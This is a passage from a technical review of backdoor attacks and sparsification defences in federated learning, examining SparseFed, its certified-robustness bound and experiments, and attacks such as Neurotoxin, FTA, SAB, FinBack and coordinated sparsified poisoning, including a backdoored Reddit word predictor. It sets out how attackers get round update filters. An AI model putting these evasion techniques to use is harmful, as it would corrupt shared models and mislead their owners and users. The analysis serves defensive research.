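Pruning lowered the mean success rate by 4.7 points and the mean main-task score by 2.4. The success rate would be about 27% even without a backdoor, so the attacks added 26 points, and pruning removed less than a fifth of that increase. GBD removed about two thirds of it with almost the same drop in main-task score. Noise removed about three fifths but ruined the model on PTB-XL and seriously damaged it on two other datasets.

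Pruning had its largest effect on PTB-XL, where it also reduced accuracy the most. On Vehicle and NUS-WIDE it didn't reduce accuracy, which agrees with the 2020 result, but it did little to stop the attacks. Noise did much better on NUS-WIDE, bringing the attack success rate close to the 50% expected without a backdoor while lowering the main-task score by only two points. This again contradicts Liu, Yi and Chen's ranking of the two defences, although BVBench uses a version of the dataset with two classes and five parties.

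An average over nine attacks can hide a large drop in one attack's success rate or an increase in another's. On KU-HAR, six of the nine attacks had success rates below 8% without any defence, so there was little to reduce. The strongest attack, BackSplitVFL, succeeded 72% of the time, but stopping it completely would have lowered the average by only about seven points. On PTB-XL, the average fell by ten points. Pruning could have slightly weakened most of the attacks, or stopped one strong attack without affecting the rest.

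On NUS-WIDE, however, five of the nine attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time, so weak attacks don't explain why pruning had such a small effect. Stopping any one of these five would have lowered the average success rate by about five points or more, but it fell by less than four. Pruning therefore stopped none of them, unless another attack grew stronger.

Zhao and colleagues don't give the pruning rate or say whether the active party stored the entries it dropped. They mostly kept the published settings for the defences, as they did for the attacks. A higher drop rate might have protected the model better but reduced its accuracy more. The results for noise may also depend on the amount used. They point out that gradients differ in size between datasets, so a fixed amount of noise can be too weak for one dataset and badly damage the model on another.

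According to Zhao and colleagues, GBD and the other three specialised defences in the benchmark rely on embeddings known to be clean, which a bank that distrusts its partner may not have. Such defences also do not always transfer well. *VFLIP* (2024) reports that its method for detecting and repairing suspicious embeddings lowered attack success by 80% to 92% on average and accuracy by only 2% to 3%. In BVBench, the method had the lowest mean attack success rate of all eight defences, 29%, but the mean main-task score fell to 18%, whereas pruning left the model usable on every dataset.

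BVBench also measures how well a defended model classifies triggered inputs. This matters to the bank because misclassifying a triggered application from a likely defaulter does harm even if the result isn't the one the attacker wanted. Pruning raised the mean score on triggered inputs only from 38% to 39%, while the pruned models scored 64% on ordinary inputs. On NUS-WIDE, noise came much closer than pruning to restoring normal performance, raising the score on triggered inputs from 49% to 72%, compared with 76% on ordinary inputs.

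## Does sparsifying the combined update stop backdoors in horizontal federated learning?

In vertical federated learning, the bank can sparsify only the gradients it returns. A server in horizontal federated learning has more control, because every change to the shared model passes through it. Panda and colleagues' defence, SparseFed, uses this control to combine sparsification with norm clipping and error feedback.

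In the main CIFAR-10 test, SparseFed cut an attack's success rate from 100% to under 5%. But that attack had no trigger, and the values of k that Panda and colleagues give for such tests lower accuracy by several points.

### How SparseFed works

In each round, the server

1. sends the current model to a random group of clients, which train on their own data and return updates;
2. shrinks any update longer than a limit L to length L;
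3. averages the clipped updates;
4. adds the average to a store of entries left over from earlier rounds;
5. applies the k entries of this total with the largest absolute values, and keeps the rest in the store.

Sparsification drops small changes because they aren't among the k largest, and clipping prevents an attacker from making large changes to many parameters at once. With a clipping limit of 1, an attacker can change one parameter by 1.0, four parameters by 0.5 each, or 100 parameters by 0.1 each.

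Sparsification needs clipping to work as a defence. Panda and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 clients, 100 of them malicious. With a clipping limit of 3, sparsification stopped the attack completely. Without clipping, the attackers scaled up their updates until their entries filled the top k, and the attack succeeded on every image they had chosen.

As an illustration, suppose there are ten clients, the clipping limit is 1 and k = 2. Nine honest clients each push parameters 1 and 2 by 0.6, so their updates have length 0.85 and the server doesn't clip them. The attacker pushes parameter 5 by 1.0. The averages for parameters 1, 2 and 5 are 0.54, 0.54 and 0.10, so the server changes parameters 1 and 2 and stores the attacker's 0.10.

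If the attacker returns every round with the same push, its entry in the store grows:

| Round | Parameters 1 and 2, each | Parameter 5, including the store | Parameters the server changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 5, and either 1 or 2 |

In round six, the server applies the attacker's whole 0.60. Clipping and averaging alone would have let through the same amount, 0.10 in each of the six rounds. Error feedback has therefore delayed this attacker without reducing its total effect.

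Momentum can shorten the delay. With momentum, the server keeps a running total of past updates, multiplies it by 0.9 each round and adds the new average. SparseFed clears this total for the entries it applies, but the attacker's entry keeps building up until the server applies it. In the example, it would reach 0.10, 0.29 and 0.56 in the first three rounds, which is enough for the server to apply it in round three.

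The server could discard the unsent entries, but honest clients with unusual data need the store too. A single client whose user writes in a rare dialect might also push parameter 5 by 1.0, and the server cannot distinguish this client from an attacker. Without the store, the model might never learn from that client.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, make the related criticism that choosing one set of entries for all clients damages honest updates, especially when clients have different kinds of data. Their own method, designed to stop untargeted attacks rather than backdoors, sparsifies each client's update separately, then leaves out any layer of an update whose size or mix of positive and negative signs is unusual. Sparsifying separately preserves more of what is distinctive about an honest client,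 but also the attacker's largest entries, so the later filter has to remove them.

Panda and colleagues don't report testing SparseFed without the store, so it isn't clear how much the store helps a persistent attacker in practice.

### How far can an attacker move the model?

Panda and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for sparsification. They define a certified radius R, a limit on how far any attack of a given strength can move the final model from the one that training would have produced without the attack:

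|θ_T − θ*_T|₁ ≤ R

Here θ_T and θ*_T are the parameters of the two models after T rounds, and the distance between them is the sum of the absolute differences. An early disturbance can grow, because honest clients compute their next gradients from the model the attacker has already changed. The bound depends on

- ρ, the most that attackers can add to the combined update in one round;
- c, a constant such that if two models are a distance D apart, no entry of their gradients differs by more than cD;
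- Λ, the sum of the learning rates over all rounds.

For a model with d parameters and no sparsification, the theorem gives

R = Λ(1 + dc)^Λ ρ

With sparsification, provided that 2k is less than d, it gives

R = Λ(1 + 2kc)^Λ (ρ + 2γ)

where γ limits how much sparsification changes the update in any round. The number 2k replaces d because the server changes only k parameters in each round. The attacked and unattacked models might change different ones, so at most 2k parameters can move further apart. The CIFAR-10 model had 6,568,640 parameters. With k = 1,000, replacing d by 2k makes that factor 3,284 times smaller.

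Even so, the bound is far too loose to certify a real model. Training lasted 2,400 rounds, and the learning rate rose to 0.2 and then fell. If the rate started and ended near zero, Λ is about 240. Panda and colleagues calculate c = 1/4 for a network with one layer but give no value for the deeper network they trained. If we use 1/4 for illustration, the growth factor is 501²⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁴⁸, with sparsification and about 10¹⁴⁹² without it. Sparsification more than halved the measured distance between the attacked and unattacked models, from about 73,000 with clipping alone to about 31,000 with SparseFed, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of that distance.

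Dropping more entries also makes γ larger. If ω is the share of the update's total absolute size that sparsification leaves out, then

γ = 2L√d · ω/(1 − ω)

With L = 5 and the CIFAR-10 model, γ is about 26,000 when sparsification leaves out half of the total size and 231,000 when it leaves out 90%. Lowering k therefore reduces one part of the bound and increases another. Because of γ, the bound is above zero even with no attacker, when the two models would be identical.

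The proof also contains a mistake. One step uses an inequality that holds only for learning rates of at least 1, and the formula can fail for smaller ones. One counterexample is a model with a single parameter θ whose gradient is −θ, so that c = 1, trained for 100 rounds from θ = 0 at a learning rate of 0.1. Without an attacker, θ stays at zero. An attacker who pushes it upwards by ρ in every round moves it to (1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1)ρ, or about 13,780ρ, which exceeds the formula's maximum of 10 × 2¹⁰ρ = 10,240ρ.

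Panda and colleagues also describe a procedure that calculates the bound round by round and avoids the faulty step. Under the same assumptions about the CIFAR-10 model, this procedure gives a growth factor of about 10³⁸⁰⁰ with sparsification, so the corrected bound is even looser.

Even a small radius wouldn't rule out a backdoor, since Wang and colleagues' theorem on edge-case backdoors shows that a small change to the weights can be enough. The bound is also too loose for Panda and colleagues' claim that SparseFed will "maintain provable robustness against any attack" to mean much in practice. Their theorem still gives a reason to expect sparsification to help, but experiments have to show whether it helps enough.

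### Tests with relabelled images

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, each of 10,000 clients held five photographs from a single class. One hundred clients took part in each round, including two malicious ones on average, and all malicious clients in a round sent the same update. The attackers chose 500 test images, gave each a random wrong label and trained the model to reproduce those labels. Attack accuracy is the share of these images that the finished model labelled as the attackers intended.

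The table shows attack accuracy, in per cent, under SparseFed, clipping alone, and two rules (trimmed mean and Bulyan) that discard values or updates far from the rest. All the defences included clipping. The attack on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, was of a different kind and is described below.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
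| Clipping alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | Training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

SparseFed removed almost all of the attack's effect on CIFAR-10. Even without an attack, a model with 80% to 90% accuracy would give an image any particular wrong label about 1% or 2% of the time by chance. On CIFAR-100, the attack still succeeded on nearly a quarter of the images.

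This attack is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor. The 500 images share no trigger, so the model has to memorise 500 separate exceptions. With a trigger, it has to learn only one rule, which may take a smaller change to the parameters. Sparsification may therefore protect less well against a backdoor than against this relabelling attack.

The CIFAR-10 result also depends on details other than k. In an appendix, Panda and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 25.6% against SparseFed with the same numbers of clients and attackers. The difference probably arises because, in federated averaging, clients multiply their gradients by the learning rate before the server clips the result. Late in training the learning rate is close to zero, so honest updates are tiny. An attacker can ignore the learning rate and send an update as large as the clipping limit allows, which may be hundreds of times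 larger than an honest one.

Panda and colleagues suggest two remedies. The server can lower the clipping limit along with the learning rate, or clients can send plain gradients and let the server apply the learning rate at the end. Sending plain gradients reduced attack accuracy from 25.6% to 5.6% with SparseFed and from 100% to 66% with clipping alone, although a better-tuned attack brought accuracy against clipping alone back to 100%. Their main result of 4.6% is much closer to 5.6% than to 25.6%, but they describe the set-up inconsistently, so it isn't certain which version produced it.

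Some of the protection may come from the way SparseFed handles momentum. In the tests with plain gradients, with clipping but no sparsification, switching off momentum reduced attack accuracy from 66% to 4.6%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images also fell, to 53%. SparseFed partly switches off momentum, because it clears the running total for each entry it applies. When k equals d, the server applies every entry and so clears all the momentum. Panda and colleagues found this setting the most robust, but the model's accuracy was only 44%.

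The SparseFed paper doesn't analyse how momentum affects robustness. Running SparseFed without clearing the momentum would show how much of the protection comes from dropping entries from the combined update.

SparseFed also worked in a smaller simulation with 1,000 clients that had similar data. Ten clients took part in each round, and 1% of clients were malicious. With a suitable k, SparseFed weakened the attack without preventing the model from learning. Clipping alone was not enough.

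### Tests closer to a real backdoor

The FEMNIST attackers wanted the model to classify every seven as a one. Panda and colleagues divided the data of about 3,500 writers among 35,000 simulated clients, of which 1,000 were malicious. Each client took part only once. The attack succeeded on 2.9% of sevens with SparseFed and 100% with clipping alone. In a similar test with fours and nines, the figures were 6.7% and 100%.

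Panda and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor because the attackers don't alter the images. But it covers a whole class of ordinary inputs, and many honest clients have correctly labelled sevens, so their updates directly counteract the attack. A server would also notice a successful attack as soon as it tested the model on sevens, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the attack isn't stealthy. Sun and colleagues' earlier attack on handwritten digits was narrower because it targeted only particular writers' sevens.

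The best test of a backdoor in the usual sense used Reddit comments. The attacker wanted a word predictor to complete the phrase "people in Athens are" with "rude". The attacker used model replacement late in training and adjusted the malicious update to fit within the clipping limit of 3. Panda and colleagues consider this a much stronger attack than relabelling images, because the phrase is so rare that few honest clients would have contradicted the attacker's completion.

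SparseFed did not prevent this backdoor. The model learned it slightly faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone, though training by honest clients then removed it much faster. Panda and colleagues attribute the faster learning to their value of k, which they had not tuned for the word predictor. They did not study durability in detail, leaving that to future work. In the later Neurotoxin tests, SparseFed also weakened the backdoor without stopping it. SparseFed therefore seems to make backdoors on rare phrases fade sooner, but not to prevent them.

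### An attacker who knows which entries count

A defence may work only because the attacker doesn't know about it. Panda and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive attack in which the attacker knows exactly which k entries the server will apply in the current round. Real attackers could not know this, because it depends on the other clients' updates. In each step of local training, the attacker

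1. computes a gradient on its wrongly labelled images and updates its local model;
2. sets its changes to zero everywhere except at those k entries;
3. rescales what remains to the largest length that clipping allows.

The attack did only negligibly better than the ordinary one, possibly because honest clients soon overwrite changes to these parameters. The gradient for the wrongly labelled images may also be small at those k entries, which would leave the attacker little gradient to use.

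The result is encouraging, but it covers only one way an attacker could adapt. It doesn't cover an attacker who avoids those parameters, as Neurotoxin does, or who plans across rounds, for instance by repeating the same small change until the server releases it from the store. Later attacks exploit other weaknesses.

### The cost in accuracy

In the introduction to the 2021 preprint, Panda and colleagues write that SparseFed lowers test accuracy by no more than 1%. The abstract, which is nearly identical in the version that Panda and colleagues published at the AISTATS conference in 2022, gives no figure for the loss. Their own results for CIFAR-10 without any attackers show a larger one:

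| Defence | Test accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | – |
| Clipping alone | 88.0% | 2.0 |
| SparseFed, k = 50,000 | 87.0% | 3.0 |
| SparseFed, k = 5,000 | 83.2% | 6.8 |
| SparseFed, k = 1,000 | 79.8% | 10.2 |

The 1% claim holds only when k = 50,000 is compared with clipping alone. According to the main text, the CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 1,000, while the appendix gives 5,000 for most of them. Either value reduces accuracy by far more than 1%.

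Panda and colleagues assume that practitioners will reject a defence that makes a model noticeably worse when nobody is attacking it. They therefore ruled out adding noise, and in most experiments they ruled out a clipping limit of 3 because it lowered performance by more than five points. By the same standard, they should have rejected SparseFed with k = 1,000 or 5,000.

The number of parameter changes helps to explain the loss. At k = 1,000, the server makes 2.4 million changes to individual parameters over 2,400 rounds, but the model has almost 6.6 million parameters, so at least 63% keep their random starting values. At k = 50,000, the server changes each parameter about 18 times on average.

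Panda and colleagues describe a procedure for automatically choosing the smallest k that doesn't lose too much of the gradient, and they say it led them to 1,000 for this model. But as printed, the procedure starts at d divided by the number of rounds in one pass through the data, which is about 65,700 here, and only increases k from there, so it could not have returned 1,000.

The larger value may be the better choice anyway. In a test with k = 50,000, 100 attackers among 10,000 clients tried to plant 500 wrong labels. Panda and colleagues considered only attacks that lowered accuracy by at most five points, since a server would notice a bigger drop. The best of these succeeded on about 5% of the images with SparseFed and about half with clipping alone. That is useful protection, given that SparseFed lowered accuracy by three points, one more than clipping alone. But the test used plain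 gradients and relabelled images, so it doesn't show that k = 50,000 would stop a backdoor with a trigger.

### Reducing uploads and checking hidden updates

SparseFed in its basic form does not reduce how much clients upload. If clients sent only their own largest entries, they would have to store the rest for their next turn. In a large network, a client may take part only once, so its stored entries would never reach the server.

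*FetchSGD* (Rothchild, Panda and colleagues, 2020) offers a way around this. Each client compresses its gradient into a Count Sketch, a small table of sums from which the server can estimate the gradient's largest entries. The client adds each gradient entry, with a random sign, to one cell in every row. Small entries tend to cancel out, while large ones remain detectable.

Sketches have the useful property that

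S(g₁ + g₂) = S(g₁) + S(g₂)

The server can therefore add the clients' sketches to get a sketch of their combined gradient. It can also keep the momentum and the unsent entries in sketch form. In each round, it estimates the k largest entries, applies them to the model and subtracts them from the stored sketch. The clients don't need to store anything between rounds.

Panda and colleagues combined this method with clipping and tested it with k = 50,000. It cut communication by a factor of ten and weakened the relabelling attack about as much as the original SparseFed did. Because uploads are smaller, clients don't need several passes of local training to save communication. They can send compressed plain gradients instead, which avoids the problem of honest clients sending tiny updates late in training.

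Both versions of SparseFed still need a way to enforce clipping when secure aggregation hides the updates. Sun and colleagues had suggested range proofs, and Panda and colleagues sketch how these could work. Each client would commit to its update and prove that the sum of its squared entries is at most L².

Panda and colleagues estimate that a recent phone could produce the main part of the proof in under 30 seconds, and that one additional proof of about a megabyte could cover the length limits of 100 clients. Defences that compare clients' updates with each other would need further secure computation, which gives SparseFed an advantage. But Panda and colleagues outline the protocol only informally and did not build it.

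## Can attackers get past sparsification, or turn it to their advantage?

When a server applies only the largest entries of the combined update, it seldom applies a backdoor attacker's changes to rarely used parameters, though these would last. The attacker can get changes to heavily used parameters applied instead, but they soon fade.

This reasoning assumes that the same parameters stay at the top from round to round and that the backdoor pulls them away from the values honest clients want, but neither is always true. It also assumes that the server does the sparsifying. When clients choose which entries to send, rarely used parameters can become the easiest to attack.

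### Avoiding the busiest parameters

Neurotoxin avoids changing the parameters that honest clients change most, so it should fail against SparseFed. In Panda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the largest k they used with the defence was 50,000, less than 0.8% of the parameters. If the ranking of parameters never changed, an attacker who avoided the top 5% would change none of the parameters the server updates.

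Zhang and colleagues make the same point, writing that SparseFed is "almost designed specifically to counter Neurotoxin". Yet in their test on Reddit comments, Neurotoxin still planted a backdoor that lasted longer than the ordinary attack's. They show this only as a curve, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

Error feedback may explain part of the result. In the earlier six-entry example, the server applied entries 1 and 5 in the first round, and the stored values then made entries 3 and 6 rank highest in the second. An attacker who compares successive versions of the model sees that entries 1 and 5 have just changed and avoids them. It can then target entries 3 and 6, which the server is about to apply. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

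The ordinary attack doesn't avoid heavily used parameters, so its changes should pass the filter more easily than Neurotoxin's, but it did worse. Passing the filter evidently helps little if honest clients push the same parameters in the opposite direction. Panda and colleagues' adaptive attack, which changed only the entries the server was about to apply, also gained almost nothing.

### A trigger that needs smaller changes

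An attacker can try to avoid the conflict with honest clients by choosing a backdoor that fits what the model has already learned. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FTA*, train a second neural network, the generator, to produce a different faint trigger for every image. If x is the image and g(x) the generator's output, the triggered image is

T(x) = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. As in IBA, the attacker first trains the generator against the current shared model, then trains the model to respond to the triggers. The attacker reuses the generator in later rounds and keeps training it, so the triggers adapt as the shared model changes.

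When the trigger is a fixed patch, the model has to learn a new feature and connect it to the target class. Qiao and colleagues argue that this produces unusual changes both in the layers that detect features and in the layers that turn features into a decision. FTA's triggers instead give an image internal features like those of real images from the target class. The model already connects these features to the target label, so it has less to learn.

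Their measurements support this in part. When they plotted the internal features of images in two dimensions, images with a fixed patch formed a separate group, while images with FTA's triggers overlapped with the target class. FTA's updates also resembled honest updates more than the ordinary attack's did, and clipping slowed FTA less.

One test of SparseFed used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 2,000 clients, two of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round. The attack began at the start of training, when honest updates are large and mostly agree, which makes a backdoor harder to plant. Neurotoxin's success rate stayed between 22% and 36%, while FTA's reached 90% by round 150. The ordinary attack and the split-trigger attack failed.

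According to Qiao and colleagues, FTA succeeds because it tends to change the same parameters as honest clients, so keeping only the top k entries doesn't remove its changes. That is plausible, but a general similarity between updates doesn't show that the attacker's changes were among the k entries the server applied.

The generator might also explain some of the success. Like SPA's optimised trigger, it might sometimes fool the model without any poisoning, and a filter on updates cannot stop that part of the attack. The model was also weak, with an accuracy of about 25% on ordinary images after 100 rounds, and may have been easier to fool than a well-trained one.

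The set-up favoured the attacker in other ways. The simulation reserved a place for a malicious client in each attack round. If the server had picked ten clients at random, one of the two malicious clients would have taken part in only about one round in a hundred. The generator trained on 1,024 images, whereas each client would hold 50 if the training set were divided evenly. Qiao and colleagues report that the attack also works with smaller sets.

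The attack also takes more computation. On Tiny ImageNet, an honest client made five passes through its data, while a malicious one made ten and trained the generator for another 30. Qiao and colleagues say that the additional time is not significant. But in the tests for *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that runs attacks and defences under common conditions, malicious clients often trained for so long that a server could stop them with a time limit. Popular attacks and defences also performed worse there than their original papers had claimed. This is a reason to be cautious about Neurotoxin's 22% to 36%, which comes from a paper proposing a rival attack.

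FTA doesn't escape the attacker's choice completely, because its backdoor fades faster than Neurotoxin's. In a separate test with plain averaging, attackers took part in at most 100 of 500 rounds. These were the success rates at the end:

| Dataset | Ordinary attack | FTA | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 12% | 73% | 82% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 37% | 82% |

We would expect this if FTA uses parameters that honest clients also change. An attacker who can keep taking part might accept the faster fading to get past the filter. An attacker with only a few rounds would prefer Neurotoxin's durability, but would have more trouble planting the backdoor.

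*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that another attack, F3BA, also planted a backdoor despite SparseFed. The paper conjectures that F3BA succeeds because its changes to the model are not necessarily small, so a filter that removes small entries will not remove all of them. The method has a basic limit because the server ranks entries by size, which is at best a rough sign of malice.

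### Attackers that sparsify their own updates

An attacker can also discard part of its own update. Xu, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *SAB*, use steganography, the hiding of messages in images, to make their trigger. A neural network encodes a short text as a faint pattern across the whole picture, and the pattern activates the backdoor. The attacker then

1. sets the largest 5% of its gradient entries to zero;
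2. sets a randomly chosen 20% of the entries to zero as well;
3. sends the rest.

The first step borrows from Neurotoxin. In Neurotoxin, the attacker ranks the entries of the honest clients' combined update, but as the formulas are written here, it ranks the entries of its own malicious gradient. Xu and colleagues themselves note that the largest entries of malicious and honest gradients are often in different places, so removing the attacker's own largest entries does not guarantee that it avoids the parameters honest clients use.

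The random deletion comes from a defence, PartFedAvg, in which clients send only part of their updates. Deleting 20% of the entries raised the attack's success rate and made the backdoor last longer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Deleting more than 20% noticeably weakened the backdoor. Xu and colleagues think random deletion keeps the model from fitting the trigger too closely. A pattern that covers the whole image is also highly redundant, so losing some of the changes does little harm to the attack.

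In the full experiment, ten of 3,000 clients took part in each round, and one of the ten was malicious during the attack. By round 1,000, hundreds of rounds after the attack had ended, SAB's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 90%, compared with 78% for a visible patch and 74% for the split trigger. On CIFAR-100, the visible patch still worked 99% of the time, so SAB had almost no room to improve on it. Because the attacks also used different triggers, these comparisons don't measure the effect of deletion.

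The SAB results are weak evidence about top-k sparsification, because the attacker deletes about 24% of its update, mostly at random, whereas SparseFed with k = 50,000 drops more than 99% of the combined update and keeps the largest entries. Xu and colleagues did not test SAB against such a filter. Their experiments do show that removing a modest share of a malicious update can help the attacker, so mildly limiting what clients send is unlikely to protect much.

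### Sending only the signs

Sparsification is one of several ways to compress a gradient. In *FinBack*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that most of the compression methods they tested did not effectively defend against backdoors. The exception was SignSGD, which prevented backdoors without greatly reducing the model's accuracy. But an attack they designed for the purpose defeated SignSGD too, so they conclude that gradient compression is not a reliable defence.

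SignSGD works very differently from top-k sparsification. Each client sends only the sign of each gradient entry, and the server moves each parameter by a fixed step in the direction that most clients chose. The earlier six-entry gradient shows the contrast:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Top-k sparsification, k = 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
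| Signs only | + | − | + | + | − | + |

Top-k sparsification keeps a few entries of each update at full size. Sign compression instead keeps only the sign of every entry, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its update by 100. Each client has one vote on each parameter, and attackers would need nearly as many votes as the honest majority to change a parameter that honest clients agree about.

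An earlier paper, *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2020), also found that a sign-based scheme resisted backdoors, in tests that included attempts to make a model classify zeros as ones and T-shirts as trousers. But sign voting had failed against a stronger attack, FTA, before FinBack. In 2023, Qiao and colleagues found that sign voting weakened older attacks that used one fixed trigger, while FTA succeeded 94% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 99% on Tiny ImageNet.

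FinBack makes small changes to the weights of selected neurons, the model's individual computing units. The attacker picks neurons where these changes don't conflict with honest training, so that honest clients don't cancel them out, and also adjusts the trigger. Against SignSGD, this raised the attack success rate from 10% to over 90%, even when only 1% of clients were malicious. With ten classes, a rate of 10% could mean that the backdoor had no effect. In one version of the attack, the server cooperates with the attacker. The version without the server's help matters more, since a dishonest server could change the model directly.

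A calculation shows how so few attackers might sway the vote. Suppose 100 honest clients and one attacker vote on a parameter that hardly matters to the honest clients, so their votes are effectively random. The honest votes split 50 to 50 about 8% of the time, and the attacker's vote then decides the direction. In the other rounds, the honest votes push the parameter up as often as down. On average, the parameter therefore moves about 8% of a full step per round in the attacker's direction. If the honest clients had agreed on a direction, the attacker's vote would have made no difference.

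Sign voting is therefore weakest on parameters that honest clients barely update, the same ones a top-k filter usually leaves unchanged. The two methods have almost opposite weaknesses, so an attack's success or failure against one is poor evidence of how it would do against the other.

SparseFed also differs from ordinary gradient compression because its server clips every update. Panda and colleagues had found that sparsification without clipping failed completely, which may explain why most methods designed to save bandwidth gave little protection.

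### When clients choose what to send

In *Sparsification Under Siege*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers can exploit sparsification when clients choose which parameters to send. If several malicious clients agree to send the same parameters and few honest clients choose them, the attackers can outnumber the honest clients on those parameters even though they are a minority overall.

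In their system, the parameters come in small blocks. Each client sends the blocks it considers most important, with a mask, a list showing which blocks these are. For each block, the server averages the values from the clients that sent it. Let fₚ be the malicious share of the clients that sent block p, and let ε limit how far an attacker's values can lie from the honest clients' average for that block. Jin and colleagues derive the bound

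ρ ≤ ε² Σₚ fₚ²

Here ρ is the squared distance between the resulting model and the one that the honest contributors alone would have produced.

The derivation is short. Suppose Nₚ clients send block p, and Aₚ of them are malicious. Replacing the honest average with the average of all contributors shifts the block by

(1/Nₚ) Σₐ (Wₐ − W′)

where a runs over the attackers, Wₐ is an attacker's version of the block and W′ is the honest average. Each of the Aₚ terms has length at most ε, so the whole shift has length at most (Aₚ/Nₚ)ε, which is fₚε. Squaring this and adding up the blocks gives the bound. (As printed, the assumption limits only the expected distance, but the proof needs a limit on every attacker's actual distance.)

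Suppose eight of 20 clients are malicious and all eight send a particular block. Each attacker wants to raise a parameter in it by 1, and any honest clients that send the block want to leave the parameter unchanged. The effect depends on how many honest clients send it and on how the server averages:

| Honest clients sending the block | Attackers' share | Block's term in the bound | Change, dividing by contributors | Change, dividing by all 20 clients |
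|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 0.16ε² | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 57% | 0.33ε² | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.64ε² | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 100% | Undefined | 1.00 | 0.40 |

When only two honest clients send the block, the attackers' share doubles from 40% to 80%, and the block's term in the bound quadruples. If no honest clients send it, the attackers control the block completely, and the bound doesn't apply because there is no honest average to compare with.

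The last column shows that this advantage depends on dividing by the number of contributors. If the server divides by all 20 clients, the attackers' influence stays at 40%. Jin and colleagues divide by contributors so that rarely chosen parameters still receive updates of a sensible size. If two honest clients each sent an increase of 1 for such a parameter and no other client sent it, dividing by 20 would raise it by only 0.1.

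Their clients also send parameter values rather than changes. A server can count a missing change as zero, but counting a missing parameter value as zero would pull the model towards zero. A server that receives changes can choose either method. SparseFed doesn't have this weakness because its server selects entries only after averaging.

Dividing by the number of contributors could make Neurotoxin's preferred parameters both durable and easy to change, so the attacker would no longer have to choose between the two. Attackers have the largest share of the average for parameters that honest clients seldom send, and honest clients also seldom correct those parameters. However, nobody has shown this for backdoors. Jin and colleagues studied attacks that reduce the model's overall accuracy.

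Their experiments don't test the coordinated choice of blocks directly either. Twenty clients, eight of them malicious, trained a small image network on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. From the tenth round, the attackers did one of four things:

- trained on systematically wrong labels;
- sent random noise in place of a trained model;
- sent updates designed to push the model away from the honest direction;
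- multiplied their updates by a large factor.

None of these standard attacks involves choosing blocks that few other clients send. Plain averaging and most existing defences often failed against them, but these failures don't show how much of the damage came from sparsification.

The clients also sent between 40% and 60% of their blocks, although Jin and colleagues say that sparsification often cuts communication by more than 99%. If each of the 12 honest clients picked half of the blocks independently at random, the chance that two or fewer picked a given block would be only 2%. If they each picked 1% of the blocks, the chance that none picked it would be 89%. Real clients partly agree about which blocks are important, so these figures exaggerate how isolated attackers would be, but heavy sparsification still gives attackers more blocks that few or no honest clients send.

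### SafeSparse

In SafeSparse, Jin and colleagues' remedy, the server checks the clients' masks before their values. It compares two clients' masks using the Jaccard similarity, the number of blocks that both sent divided by the number that at least one sent. If one client sends blocks 1 to 4 and another sends blocks 3 to 6, they share two of six blocks, so the similarity is 0.33.

Each client's score is its average similarity to all the others. The server excludes clients with scores below

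β × (highest score + lowest score) / 2

where β is normally 0.6. It then compares the remaining clients by the signs of their changes, using only the blocks that both clients in a pair sent. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, attackers resembled each other in this respect more than honest clients did. The server therefore looks for tight groups of clients with similar signs and excludes them as coordinated attackers. It averages what is left.

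The mask check relies on honest clients choosing similar blocks. Jin and colleagues say in their introduction that honest masks barely overlap when clients have different kinds of data, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 show considerable overlap. Their clients normally sent half of their blocks, so some overlap was inevitable.

The check also does little against the attack that motivated it. Suppose the eight attackers all send the same blocks, none of which any honest client sends. Each attacker's mask is identical to seven of the other 19, so its score is 7/19, or 0.37. Even if the 12 honest clients also had identical masks, their scores would be 11/19, or 0.58, and the threshold would be 0.28, so the attackers would pass. If the average similarity between honest masks were only 0.2, the honest clients' scores would be about 0.12 and the threshold about 0.15. The server would then exclude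 the honest clients and keep the attackers.

That leaves the comparison of signs. In the experiments, SafeSparse improved the model's accuracy under attack by up to 25.7%, and at its normal settings it usually kept the model working. But its success depends on a setting, γ, which determines how many similar clients make up a suspicious group. With 20 clients, γ = 0.40 requires a group of eight, the same as the number of attackers. At γ = 0.45, the minimum is nine, so eight attackers cannot form a group by themselves. With this setting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data fell to between 9% and 14%, about the level of random guessing, under three of the four attacks.

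Jin and colleagues normally use γ = 0.2, which requires a group of four, and they tested with four to eight attackers, but a backdoor may need only one. A single attacker cannot form a group of four, and it could avoid an unusual mask by sending mostly popular blocks and a few that hardly any other client sends. If no other client sent one of those blocks, the server would adopt the attacker's values for it unchanged.

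## How does sparsification compare with other defences?

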